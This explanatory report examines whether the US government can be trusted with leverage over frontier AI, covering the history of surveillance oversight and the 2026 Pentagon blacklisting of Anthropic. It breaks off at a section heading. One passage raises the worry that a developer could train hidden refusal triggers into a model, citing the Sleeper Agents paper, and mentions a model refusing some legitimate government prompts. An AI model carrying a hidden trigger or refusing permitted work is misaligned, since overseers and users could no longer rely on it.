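# Can the United States Government Be Trusted with Leverage over Frontier AI?

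## What leverage over frontier AI is, and what trust in its holder requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The United States government has leverage over these companies, meaning that it can make them do or stop something through law, contracts, money or threats. Federal officials used a good deal of this leverage in 2026. For example, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier, and an export order took its Fable 5 model offline. Many people agree that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but they disagree about whether that should be the federal government, and under what limits.

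### Where the leverage comes from

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips called GPUs and adjusting the numbers inside the model until its output improves. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Training takes far more hardware than running the model. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it.

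Few firms can afford training on that scale, and those few depend on a small number of other companies. As Barnett describes the supply chain, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machinery those factories need, and most of the chips sit in relatively few large data centres, mainly in the United States. To recover what they spend, AI developers also need customers, many of them foreign. A state can use any of these dependencies as leverage, but only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights. Once the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, no licence or contract covers everyone who can run the model.

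The levers themselves are a mixed lot.

- **Purchasing:** the government can insist on contract terms such as "all lawful uses", which lets it use a model for anything the law permits, and it can shut a firm out of defence work with a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that the supplier endangers government systems.
- **Export licences:** the Commerce Department can decide which foreigners may receive a technology, including foreign nationals inside the United States.
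- **Pre-release review:** officials examine a new model before customers get it, which gives them a chance to delay it.
- **Investigation:** a subpoena or lawsuit costs a company money and its executives' time even if no penalty follows.
- **Ownership:** a shareholding can bring the state votes or a share of the profits, and at the far end lies nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or full control of a private company.
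- **Compelled production:** under the Defense Production Act of 1950 the president can require firms to put government orders ahead of others.

Some writers on AI governance use the term soft nationalisation for the gradual, combined use of such levers. On their account, a government worried about cyberattacks or a rival's progress doesn't need to buy a developer. It can start with reporting requirements, then limit who may use a model or how much computing power may go into the next one, then vet staff and dictate security, adding a step whenever the last one seems too weak. Full nationalisation would be expensive and legally risky because the companies are so large. Sceptics reply that cost and law would matter little if officials came to believe that AI would decide the country's survival. On both views, the government's control would extend beyond what it owns.

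### Two errors, and the case on each side

A government can fail by lacking the power to stop a dangerous model, or by using such power without good cause, against a harmless model or a company that has annoyed it. Protecting against one failure often makes the other more likely. If officials needed a court order before any shutdown, for example, they would commit fewer abuses but lose days in a real emergency. Some protections cause no delay, such as a duty to publish the reasons for a shutdown a month afterwards.

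The potential harm from leaving a dangerous model running skews an expected-value calculation toward shutdown. If that harm were a thousand times the harm of a mistaken shutdown, about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is dangerous would justify shutting it down. A great many models could meet that bar, and the officials who want to act are usually the ones who estimate the probability, often from classified evidence. The calculation also treats each mistaken shutdown as a separate, bounded loss, but after a run of them every developer would learn to keep the president's favor.

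One argument for government leverage is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Another is that the government has security knowledge companies lack, because its intelligence agencies watch what foreign states steal and its weapons scientists know which technical details are dangerous. A third argument concerns timing. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, asks whether governments could still restrain development if they one day concluded that continuing it carried unacceptable risk.

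Barnett imagines a regime that forbids training above a set amount of computation, moves large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and tracks new chips as factories make them. Four groups of developments could defeat it. Chips may spread too widely to track. Better methods may let people train dangerous models below the threshold. Somebody may train or release such a model before the regime exists, after which nobody can prove that every copy of the weights is gone. Political obstacles may also arise if companies grow too influential or rival states refuse inspection. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a thousandfold fall would take a little over six years at the slowest rate and less than two at the fastest. Barnett judges such progress almost impossible to reverse and sees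 no clear point of no return, and therefore advises governments to act early.

This is a good argument for keeping the ability to stop a dangerous model, but a weaker one for most of the levers listed above. For now, Barnett recommends laying the groundwork through chip tracking, mandatory reporting of capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, research on monitoring, and diplomacy with China. None of these measures requires unrestricted power to punish a particular company. Barnett also sees governments as a possible cause of the problem, since they may stockpile chips or keep them in military sites that outsiders can't inspect.

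The main argument against leverage is that the executive branch already commands the army, the federal police and the prosecutors. Presidents have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. An executive that also controlled the strongest AI would need fewer of them. Powers over who gets a model and what it will do could also be used to reduce that need, even if they were created for safety. The next president would inherit these powers, even if the people who created them distrust that president.

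Both arguments depend on who would otherwise hold the power. If the government cannot stop a release, the decision rests with company executives, a foreign state, or nobody. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), a June survey of 1,002 registered voters, found that more of them saw Big Tech than big government as the greater threat to the country. A finding against the government would therefore not favour the companies, whose own record needs the same scrutiny.

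### Competence, restraint and accountability

Whether the government can be trusted is too vague a question for judging a particular decision, so it helps to divide it into parts. One part is competence, which means that officials identified a real danger, chose a tool that reduced it, and understood the tool's drawbacks beforehand. For example, a shutdown aimed at a capability that three rival models also offer would do badly on this test.

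Officials show restraint when they use the power only when they need it, go no further than the danger requires, and treat like cases alike. The evidence for restraint comes largely from comparing how the government treated competitors with similar products, or companies whose executives had praised the administration and those whose executives had criticised it. Officials are accountable if someone outside the executive branch can see the decision, contest it and get it reversed while the reversal still matters.

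A government can pass one of these tests and fail another, since skilled officials may be vindictive and fair-minded ones may misunderstand the technology. But without accountability, outsiders have little way to judge whether it passes the other two, because they can't tell a sound decision from a spiteful one when the reasons are secret.

### The ordinary checks

A check is a person, body or rule that can expose, stop or reverse a use of government power. Congress writes the statutes behind most of the levers, controls spending and can summon officials to testify, though it tends to question them less aggressively when the president's party has the majority. Courts can halt an unlawful order, but only if somebody sues, and a company that depends on federal contracts may prefer to settle. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs in federal agencies under a 1978 law, can read files, question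 staff and report what they find, but they cannot reverse a decision, and the president can dismiss them. The press relies heavily on people willing to talk. Elections come every two or four years and are decided on many issues at once, so they are a poor remedy for a company that has lost two months of sales.

Courts can act quickly on a single order, but they often defer to the executive's judgment, especially on national security, which is the concern here. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court would not let an outside board second-guess the navy's refusal of a security clearance to a worker at a submarine facility. Judges explain that they lack access to intelligence and the expertise to assess it, and that a mistake could be deadly. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean instead of deferring to an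 agency's reading, but it did not tell them to reassess security threats. An AI developer challenging an order therefore has a better chance arguing that no law authorises the order than arguing that its model is safe.

How much better depends on a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he lacked the power. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts came to treat as the leading one, sorted presidential acts into three categories:

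1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on circumstances.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then at its lowest, and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

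Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had laid down other procedures for such emergencies. Export controls and production orders usually start in the first category, since Congress passed statutes for them, and the dispute is then over how much those statutes authorize. An informal request to hold back a model is harder to place. It may never reach a judge, because someone would have to sue, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*.

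### Whom Americans trust with the power

Public trust in the federal government is close to its lowest recorded level. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that 17% of Americans in September 2025 trusted "the government in Washington to do what is right" just about always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958. A later poll by Napolitan News Service (2026) put the figure at 24%. It asked 1,000 registered voters on 18–19 May 2026 how often they trust the federal government "to do the right thing". The higher figure does not show a recovery, because the two polls differ in population and wording, and Napolitan had recorded 29% in March. Americans also trust what agencies publish less than they did, which matters when an order rests on evidence that only officials have seen. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information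 about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16%.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The White House had changed hands in between, and the share without confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). Partisanship explains these shifts but not the overall lack of confidence, which most people in both parties shared in both years.

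Americans still want the government to act. About 8 in 10 adults think it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a February and March survey of 1,330 adults, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said state governments should, and the rest were unsure (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

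People can support a federal lead on AI without supporting presidential control. When Fox News asked voters in another poll who should oversee AI, 28% picked the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey from March and April 2025 that asked 2,000 adults whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "None of the above." Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half preferred a public-private or multinational partnership to the US government or private firms alone.

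The Anthropic dispute led pollsters to ask whether AI companies should be able to limit the military's use of their tools. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,976 adults commissioned by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. In that survey, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. YouGov (2026) found a narrower margin in March, when 44% thought companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools and 25% thought the military should be able to use them any way it wants. Democrats sided with the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans sided with the military by 47% to 24%. Many Americans would thus let executives they distrust refuse the Pentagon, and 86% in the Quinnipiac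 survey would also hold those executives to independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This may be because people want the power divided, though pollsters didn't ask them this directly in any of these surveys.

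## The record of domestic surveillance and its watchdogs

Federal agencies have intercepted Americans' private messages for most of a century, mostly in secret. Enough of their files are now public to compare what officials did with what the rules allowed, and few other secret powers have such a long record. Surveillance is also one of the things the government may want frontier models for.

### From COINTELPRO to a secret court

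In 1956 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt the Communist Party. Over the next fifteen years it extended the programme to civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired and stirred up fights between rival groups. In 1964 the bureau mailed Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from bugged hotel rooms, with a letter that King took as urging him to kill himself. The public learned of the programme because burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent the files to newspapers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, shut it down the next month.

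A Senate committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee found that the FBI had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. Three telegraph companies had given millions of private telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, at officials' request and without a warrant. According to the committee, every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, Democratic and Republican, had let the agencies handle political intelligence.

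Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). To wiretap someone inside the country for intelligence purposes, the government must usually show a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven members from federal district judges.

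The FISA court normally hears only from the government, so its judges depend on the government's accuracy. The Justice Department's inspector general randomly sampled 29 FBI wiretap applications and found errors in all of them, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020). The court does sometimes refuse government requests. In January 2025, it turned down an FBI request to use a classified technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

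### Telephone records and the meaning of "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the government demand business records "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. Officials privately took this to cover records of almost every telephone call in the country. They reasoned that all the records were relevant because any call might later link a suspect to an accomplice, and analysts could find the link only if they held every record. The FISA court accepted this reading in 2006 and renewed its approval every few months. The NSA collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

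Outsiders had almost no way to object. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had spied on them. At a public hearing in March, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir." In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists the court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records.

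The checks then worked fairly fast. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. A federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion in May 2015, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a month later. The Act left the records with phone companies and required agencies to get the FISA court's approval to search them for a specific term. It also provided for outside lawyers to argue against the government in important FISA cases. The NSA abandoned even this smaller programme in 2019, and Section 215 expired in 2020.

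### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008. It lets the government collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The FISA court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to ODNI. When a target writes to someone in Chicago, the agencies get that message too, and officials can later search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. An FBI employee who runs such a search must be looking for foreign intelligence, tailor the search to it, and have specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely.

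The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) recounts that Justice Department reviewers saw improper FBI searches increase from about 2016. Some staff misunderstood the standard, and the software let them search a long list of names at once. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The FBI changed its systems and training, but the violations continued.

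The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, according to an opinion that the court wrote in April 2022 and the government released in May 2023. *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023) describes searches for people involved in the George Floyd protests of 2020, for suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The targets came from both left and right, which suggests carelessness more than a partisan plan. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) summarises another opinion, which mentions a search for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

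The court approved the programme again in 2022, while warning that it might cut the number of FBI staff with access. The digital-rights group EFF took this as proof that the court could not protect Americans, since it kept renewing the programme after each set of violations. But the FBI did change. Its software stopped searching Section 702 data by default, and staff had to justify each search for an American in writing. In 2024 Congress made several of these rules law, required a supervisor or lawyer to approve such searches beforehand, and ordered the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives the results:

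| Year | FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The table counts all such searches, proper and improper. The fact sheet puts compliance at 98.9%, which would mean about 80 improper searches in 2025. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agreed that the widespread violations appeared to have stopped and that most of the remaining errors were slips such as typos. But it had only a year of data and would not predict that the improvement would last. Some officials told it they now feared that nervous staff were skipping searches they ought to run.

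The FBI gave no reason for the 34% rise in 2025, and a spokesperson declined to comment to The Record. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the number of searches the FBI classes as sensitive rose from 227 to 839. These searches concern political, media or religious groups, or prominent people in them. The increase may reflect real threats to such people, since the FBI also runs searches about victims, but a watchdog would want to examine this figure most.

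### The 2026 renewal

Congress gives Section 702 an expiry date so that the agencies must seek its renewal. In April 2026, Republican defections defeated proposed five-year and 18-month extensions. The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. The bill would have added requirements for approval by lawyers and a written justification to ODNI for each search, and a penalty of up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. According to WYSU (2026), the bill failed in the Senate because Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. Congress instead extended Section 702 for 45 days.

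President Trump then picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing-finance official, to lead ODNI for a short time. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed as a result. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate on 5 June. The House failed to pass a short-term extension on 11 June, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

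Collection continued anyway because the FISA court had approved another year of surveillance on 17 March, and under the transition rules such approvals remain in force after the statute expires. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Yahoo tested a similar rule during a lapse in 2008 by refusing to hand over data, and lost. Collection can therefore continue for nine months after Congress withholds its consent. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. Such an order would substitute presidential authority for a statute that Congress had declined to renew.

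In November the heads of ODNI, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA. Its supporters, including leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to act before the new Congress took office. Wyden and other opponents wanted a warrant requirement first. More than 25 civil society groups objected to a plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, and as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to do so, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

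### What agencies can buy

All these fights concern data that the government compels companies to hand over. It can also buy data. Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers collect, package and sell the records. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic, lists some of the purchases. Military customers bought location data that came partly from a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. Several defence agencies, including the NSA, bought records that can reveal which websites people visit. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought the locations of phones inside the United States, and its staff needed only internal approval to search them. (It said in 2021 that it had given that approval five times in two and a half years.)

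Under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), an agency would need a warrant to demand much of this from a phone company. The Supreme Court had held in the 1970s that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for certain records they share with a business, such as bank records and dialled numbers, but in *Carpenter* it made an exception. The police had obtained months of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, and the Court held that getting even seven days of such records was a search that required a warrant. It reasoned that the records let the police reconstruct anyone's past movements with almost no effort.

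*Carpenter* concerned a demand to a phone company in a criminal case. The Court called its decision narrow and did not address collection for foreign affairs or national security. Building on those limits, government lawyers argue that *Carpenter* may not apply to data sold openly, that intelligence work may count as a special need, and that the seller can consent to the sale. The main privacy statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, restricts what communications companies may give the government but does not cover data brokers. Under the Defense Department's manual, anything the public can buy counts as "publicly available".

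Defenders of the purchases say it would be odd to bar an American agency from buying what an advertiser or a foreign spy service can buy, but the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. ODNI's advisers conceded in 2022 that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, and that smartphones had the same effect. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to ban such purchases without a court order, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

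Until recently, the cost of labour limited what agencies could do with the data. If an analyst needs two hours to work out who owns a phone, where that person works and whom they meet, profiling ten million people takes 20 million hours, or a year's work for about 10,000 analysts. An agency would reserve that effort for people it had some reason to suspect. A language model can do the same job in minutes for a small sum, and can combine location trails, browsing records and social media posts without anyone first putting them into a common format. Customs and Border Protection already uses software to pick out drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious. An error rate of 1% across ten million profiles would mean 100,000 wrong ones.

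### Why "all lawful uses" permits so much

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" of a model could still permit mass surveillance. Suppose an agency wants to know who attended a demonstration. It buys the location records of every phone that was in the square. A model finds the address where each phone is kept overnight, matches it to a name in public records, and adds the person's employer, friends and political posts. On the government's reading of *Carpenter*, the agency needs no warrant at any step. The First Amendment would forbid officials to punish people for attending, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts files on political activity, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. But people would have to learn that a file existed before they could sue over it.

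The executive branch often decides in secret what the law allows. After September 2001, the Justice Department's lawyers approved StellarWind, a warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. A vendor that agrees to all lawful uses also agrees to whatever future officials conclude is lawful, and it may never learn that their interpretation has changed. Anthropic cited this gap when it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance. The government can fairly answer that Congress, not a private company, should decide what agencies may do, but Congress has so far decided very little about purchased data.

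### The watchdogs since January 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the one at the Defense Department. Under a 2022 law the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate them, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The Justice Department's inspector general was not dismissed, and that office later published its review of FBI searches.

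Trump also removed the three Democrats on the PCLOB, which left one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum. In 2023 those three had formed the majority that recommended requiring court approval for searches about Americans. Two of them, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July. Williams was still the only member listed when the board's staff published their April 2026 report, which called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and described its privacy protections as robust. The staff's figures are credible because the inspector general and the FISA court had reached similar conclusions about the FBI's compliance, but no one was left on the board to dissent from the report.

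The FBI has also weakened its own auditing. In March 2025 it told the office that audits its Section 702 searches that the office would lose its separate status, and the head of the office resigned in April. There is less to audit outside Section 702. GAO (2026), Congress's audit agency, examined the FBI's "assessments", which are inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. It found that the bureau relied on staff to report their own breaches of the rules, which the FBI itself says probably undercounts them.

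### Whether the checks worked

Officials can point out that each of these abuses came to light and led to reform. Congress created the FISA court after COINTELPRO and ended the bulk collection of phone records after Snowden, and improper FBI searches fell from hundreds of thousands to perhaps dozens a year. Critics can respond that people broke the law to expose both COINTELPRO, which had run for fifteen years before the burglary, and the phone records programme, which had run for seven years under the court's approval before the leak.

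The case of the FBI searches is more encouraging, because reviewers inside the government found the problem without a leak. They could find it because the FBI had to follow a written standard and open its searches to people outside the bureau, who reported violations to a court. Still, about six years passed between the first signs of trouble and a clear improvement. A court and congressional committees also oversaw the phone records programme, but they had accepted the secret interpretation of the law that made it possible. Oversight of purchased data has the same weakness today, since agencies interpret the law for themselves and no judge has to approve a search. The reviewers who did the most to correct the FBI also had protections that the president has since shown he can ignore with little consequence. Even at its best, this kind of oversight took years, and an AI company fighting a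 mistaken shutdown would need an answer within weeks.

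## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, in a dispute that began with two clauses in a contract, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. A judge suspended the order 27 days later, much faster than any court corrected the surveillance programmes. But in late November two federal courts still disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully, and the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its supply chain.

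### A contract with two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, recounts the relationship in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements around the same time.

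By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

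In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, instructing officials in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

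Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, such as cheaply profiling millions of people from purchased data. It also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. No American statute bans such weapons. The Pentagon's directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

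Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon still refused to promise not to do either, because a written promise would let a supplier hold future commanders to the supplier's reading of it. Anthropic wanted the promise because government lawyers could change their reading of the law.

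### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Their emails stayed courteous while the public argument grew sharper. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

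Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said nothing about its models being unsafe. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

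Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence orders and give them priority, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime. The Biden administration had used the act on AI developers in 2023, but only to make them report on their most powerful models.

It is uncertain whether the act could have removed Anthropic's limits. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude to the military without the two limits. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract. If Claude had then refused a task, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to train a new version, which is a much larger demand than requiring a company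 to fill one order before others. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on the question.

Lin found the two threats inconsistent because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. A supplier can be both, and a military that depends on a company it distrusts has a serious problem. But officials who really expected sabotage would have little reason to force the company to keep supplying them.

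### The ban and the paperwork

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, read literally, meant that military suppliers could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

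Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were soon passing on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic. The agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

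The Pentagon assembled its justification after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum one business day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received the letter designating it a national security risk.

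### Why the Pentagon objected

The government's main argument is that elected leaders, not a supplier's executives, should decide how the country fights. On this view, Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is making defence policy. If every supplier did so, commanders would have to remember which software they could use for which lawful mission. Amodei accepted the general principle, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the military faces operational uncertainty if the vendor of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

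Michael said this had already come up in the negotiations. In a court declaration, he described a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a military software contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials could reasonably wonder what would happen if the company objected to a later use.

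The Pentagon's technical worry was that Anthropic might build its objections into the model. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently because the agency was using a version with safeguards meant for the public. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a company could also train a model to refuse in ways that users would discover only when they needed it most. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic paper, showed that a model can be trained to behave normally until it meets a trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour.

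Any of these would be a sensible reason to buy from another company, and nobody in the litigation disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The lawsuits concern the further steps the government took: the label, the ban across civilian agencies, and the order to contractors. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) contrasts these threats and punitive measures with the Pentagon's published strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems.

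### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual process for barring a contractor, and both were written to guard against sabotage. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers only the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers agencies across the government and a wider range of information technology.

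Anthropic challenged both designations in court on 9 March. It had to use two courts because the 2018 act sends challenges straight to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, with a 60-day deadline (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in an ordinary trial court in San Francisco, together with Trump's and Hegseth's orders.

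| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Because of the difference in wording, the government does not have to call an American company an adversary under the 2018 act, but it still has to identify a risk of sabotage, malicious functions or some other manipulation of the product.

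### Judge Lin and the case for retaliation

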